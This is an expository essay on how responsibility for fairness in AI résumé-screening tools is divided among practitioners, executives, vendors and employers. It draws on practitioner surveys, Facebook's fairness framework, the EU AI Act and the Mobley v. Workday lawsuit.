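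Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, received 54 responses to a survey and interviewed six practitioners in Britain. They asked survey respondents who in their company should be responsible for the ethical design of AI products. Thirteen (24%) said everyone involved should be, and only seven (13%) said the executive team should share the responsibility.

The figure for executives is probably too low, because people who answered "everyone" presumably included them. If nobody gave both answers, 37% wanted executives to have some responsibility. The results are a poor guide to practitioners in general, because the researchers recruited through social media and mailing lists and a single response moves each figure by nearly two percentage points. The question also did not define "responsible". Someone could think that all staff should notice unfairness but that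 only executives should answer for it.

### The case for taking the choice away from individuals

Morley and colleagues' interviewees warned that practitioners who feel responsible but lack support from senior managers or a proper whistleblowing policy become vulnerable to retaliation and burnout. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until a dispute over a research paper ended her employment there in 2020. In the survey, fewer than two-thirds of respondents were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think through the ethics of their decisions.

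Participants in the study by Madaio and colleagues also said they lacked power. One said that managers focused on business goals were "not very interested in having this conversation", but that the subject could reach every level of a company once its executives supported it. Another said that fairness evaluations were very hard to prioritise without clear funding. An engineer asked to protect older applicants without a budget for data can do little to help them, but can still be blamed for failing.

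Leaving the choice to whoever cares most also burdens staff unevenly. Morley and colleagues did not study this themselves, but they think that workers from ethnic minorities run a greater risk of retaliation, and note that others often expect these workers to act as the company's conscience. A company that formally assigned the work would at least depend less on volunteers.

Leaving the choice to a data scientist also raises a question of legitimacy, because the applicants never agreed to let one decide whether age matters more than disability. Even an expert with ample time would be deciding for strangers based on personal values. This is a good reason to move the choice to people who answer to more than one team, though the applicants haven't given a vice-president of sales a mandate either.

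### Many hands, and the choices that stay behind

The main objection is that people can keep passing a choice on until nobody has to answer for it. *No One to Blame* (2026), which sorts the causes of unaccountability in AI into nine categories, argues that shared responsibility within an organisation can be so diluted that no single person is answerable for a bad outcome. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same problem between organisations as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to find where a failure began.

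These works show that the worry is common, but they are not all independent evidence for it. *No One to Blame* cites Widder and Nafus for its point about shared responsibility, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also relies on them when it describes people who take responsibility only for the components they control. The structure of the industry gives independent grounds for concern. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, it is difficult to establish who caused a result in an AI supply chain because different firms produce, deploy and use a system, the firms and the data flows between them keep changing, and the largest providers operate at several stages at once.

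The other objection is that a list never removes the choice completely. Suppose head office tells every team to compare applicants by age, but an engineer still has to decide where to divide the young from the old. The résumé tool selected 300 of 1,000 applicants, as follows.

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| 30 to 39 | 500 | 195 | 39% |
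| 40 or over | 300 | 55 | 18.3% |

If an engineer divides the applicants at age 40, the selection rate is 35% for the younger group and 18.3% for the older group, an impact ratio of 0.52 that puts older people at a disadvantage. If another engineer divides them at 30, the rates are 25% and 31.3%, the ratio is 0.80, and the younger group appears to be at a disadvantage. Both engineers have followed the instruction. If head office is responsible only for specifying "age" and the engineer only for the arithmetic, nobody is responsible for deciding where to divide the groups.

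Practitioners who apply somebody else's list therefore still need to report the choices they make in applying it. None of these studies tested whether being given a list makes people less likely to report them. A company could test this by giving some teams a list that omits an obvious characteristic, asking similar teams to write their own list, and counting how many teams in each group mention that characteristic.

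### Facebook's attempt to separate values from measurement

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto et al., 2021), a paper from Facebook, proposes dividing the work so that someone is responsible for each part. It describes three levels at which a system can be unfair. The product level concerns the system's goals and whose interests it favours. The policy level concerns the rules that turn the organisation's values into practice. The implementation level concerns whether the software and the people labelling its data apply those rules correctly.

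Their procedure begins with a catalogue of the costs and benefits a system may bring to different groups. People at the product and policy levels then decide explicitly which of these to prioritize, and for whom. Engineers at the implementation level measure whether the system makes the trade-off they chose.

One of the measurements works backwards from a system's decisions to the values they imply. Suppose that wrongly selecting an applicant costs the employer *c*₁ and wrongly rejecting one costs *c*₂. It makes sense to select an applicant whose probability of success is *p* only if the expected cost of rejection is greater:

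*p* × *c*₂ > (1 − *p*) × *c*₁, or *p* > *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If a wrong selection is as bad as a wrong rejection, the tool should select anyone with a better than even chance of succeeding. An analyst can therefore infer how the tool weighs the two mistakes from the share of applicants who only just passed and went on to succeed, which Facebook's researchers call the prevalence at the threshold. If that share is 50% for younger applicants and 80% for older ones, the tool is treating the two mistakes as equally bad for younger applicants, but a wrong selection as four times as bad as a wrong rejection for older ones (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). For human labellers, the researchers used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to infer whether people applied a stricter standard to one group than to another.

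This gives engineers something definite to take to their managers. A manager can easily evade the question "Is the tool fair?", but one who approves a standard four times as strict for older people has made a recognisable decision and can be asked to defend it. The division also helps send problems to the right people. In one face-analysis system the researchers mention, better training data greatly reduced errors with darker-skinned faces. Critics then objected that some uses of such software were wrong however accurate it was, an objection engineers cannot resolve by improving the training data.

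Madaio and colleagues reject Facebook's claim to "disentangle" the two kinds of question. They argue that organisational pressures shape every part of fairness work, including decisions about data and measures that look purely technical. Bakalar and colleagues themselves describe their levels as "deeply intertwined".

The résumé tool shows why the objection matters. To calculate the figures of 50% and 80%, someone has to decide who "succeeded", and the obvious evidence is managers' ratings. If prejudiced managers gave good ratings to only five in every eight older employees who did the job well, the measured figure for older applicants would fall from 80% to 50%, and the tool would seem to apply the same standard to everyone. Bakalar and colleagues look for bias in the labels people assign, but they set aside the question of which label to use, which is as much about values as the questions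 they send to managers.

So the objection shows that measurement is not free of values, but it doesn't rule out the division of labour. A company can still require named managers to approve the trade-off, provided engineers send back the value questions that come up during measurement. The proposal is least developed here. Bakalar and colleagues leave the details of the company's decision-making processes to future work. They also describe their own employer's approach, so outsiders cannot tell how often managers made the explicit choices it requires.

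### Duties on each side of a sale

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides duties between the developer of a high-risk system, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The developer must examine its data for bias and supply instructions that include, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign human oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, and monitor the system in use. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the developer's duties.

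For the résumé tool, the developer would have to look for age bias in the training data, and the employer would have to notice if few older applicants reached an interview. Once these duties begin to apply to hiring tools in December 2027, each company will have to answer to public authorities for its part.

The division only works if suppliers pass on information with the product. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. A supplier may keep the information confidential or not know about the risk either, or the risk may arise only when components from different suppliers interact. The paper would leave primary responsibility with the company using the AI, but would also give suppliers duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. By that standard,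 the developer should answer for choosing to reward recent qualifications, and the employer for ignoring a shortlist with hardly anyone over 40 on it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) adds that the right division of responsibility may depend on how developers release a system and what they disclose about it. An employer that downloads an open model and can inspect and change it has more control than one that rents a finished product and sees only the scores.

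The Act's duties are mainly between companies and regulators, and a fine for breaking them does not compensate a rejected applicant. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim damages, but the EU has withdrawn it, as AIhub notes. Applicants in Europe still have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, a rejected job applicant is testing how far that law applies to a supplier. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs with employers that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that every application failed. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job that, he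 says, closely matched one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal laws cover employers and employment agencies. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley found the vacancies himself and screening people is different from finding them. But the laws on race, age and disability define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed it their traditional function of rejecting applicants.

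Lin tested the argument with an imaginary case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers that buy it don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor were exempt as well, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin also explained that a vendor is not liable as an employer's agent when its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. For example, the maker of a spreadsheet is not the agent of an employer that uses it to filter out everyone over 40.

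Employers remain liable when they delegate, and the ruling extends liability to the supplier as well. It does not extend it to individual staff. Workday relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 appeal decision that supervisors are not personally liable under the race and age laws. Lin distinguished Workday from a supervisor who has limited resources and works under an employer's close control. The appeal judges in *Miller* had expected an employer that paid damages to correct the employee responsible. A data scientist who left age out of the tests is therefore unlikely to be sued under these laws, but could well be disciplined for a choice that a manager or customer made.

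Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination by race and age because Mobley had not given enough facts to suggest that Workday intended the result. The disparate impact claims went ahead. She compared Mobley's many rejections to an employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. That made the claims plausible, which was all he had to show at that stage. His rejections are weaker evidence of bias than the rejection of a hundred different people would be, because something particular to his résumé could explain them all.

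The case has since grown. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin gave preliminary permission in May 2025 for other applicants to join the age claim, and that July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. She approved a plan for notifying them in December 2025. A practical advantage of suing a supplier is that someone rejected by 50 employers can challenge the common tool once, instead of bringing 50 cases against employers that may not know how it works.

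On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed most of the latest amendments to the lawsuit, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday even when it screened people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. She also kept a claim that the software rejects people based on signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

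After more than three years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin assumed that Mobley's allegations were true in the ruling on agents, which other courts need not follow. Suppliers still have a reason to test for age bias, even if no customer asks them to.

### Keeping someone answerable

A company can make someone answerable for each decision from the start by naming an owner, rather than relying on a lawsuit years later to establish who was liable. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, recommends working out these roles while an organisation develops a system, and discusses a proposal to give conflicting responsibilities to separate bodies. For the résumé tool, one person might be responsible for choosing the age bands and another for deciding whether to release the product, and neither person's bonus should depend on selling it.

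The person named as responsible for a decision needs the authority to act on it. Widder and Nafus point out that staff who "own" responsible AI programmes often have little ability to change anything. If an owner cannot delay a release or pay for data, the company has only picked someone to blame in advance. The employer needs to name an owner too, because the developer's owner may never see who gets an interview.

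The owner should record the reasons for each choice, as company standards such as Microsoft's already require for some decisions. The most useful entries state what the team left out, such as "We did not compare applicants over 55, because the test data contained only nine." An employer that receives this note with the product can run the missing comparison on its own applicants. Morley and colleagues go further. They favour recording why a company built a system and how it affects people, and opening those records to outside scrutiny. Companies may resist because a recorded omission could help a claimant in court.

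Information also has to get back to the developer. One company in Widder and Nafus's study offered its software either as an anonymous download or through an email sign-up. A participant preferred the sign-up because the company then knew who its customers were and could contact them. Contact details like these would let a developer warn every employer when one of them discovered an age gap.

Staff need a safe way to object to choices others have made. One of Widder and Nafus's participants examined videos of garment workers that a client had supplied for "object tracking". The workers' day ran from six in the morning until nine at night, and she feared that the system would record their breaks as idleness. Her team quietly gave the project a low priority until the client went away. This worked, but nobody had to answer the objection, and the client could take the same request to another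 firm. Morley and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies to have whistleblowing policies that outsiders can audit, and think that unions could protect staff who speak publicly. Half of their survey respondents said they would leave their job over an ethical concern, but if they did, the people who remained would still make the decision.

Applicants also need a way to question a decision. Under the AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system will be able to ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. An explanation would help a 55-year-old applicant only if the employer could find out how the tool treats older applicants. The employer's contract could require the developer to investigate complaints about the ranking and reply by a fixed date.
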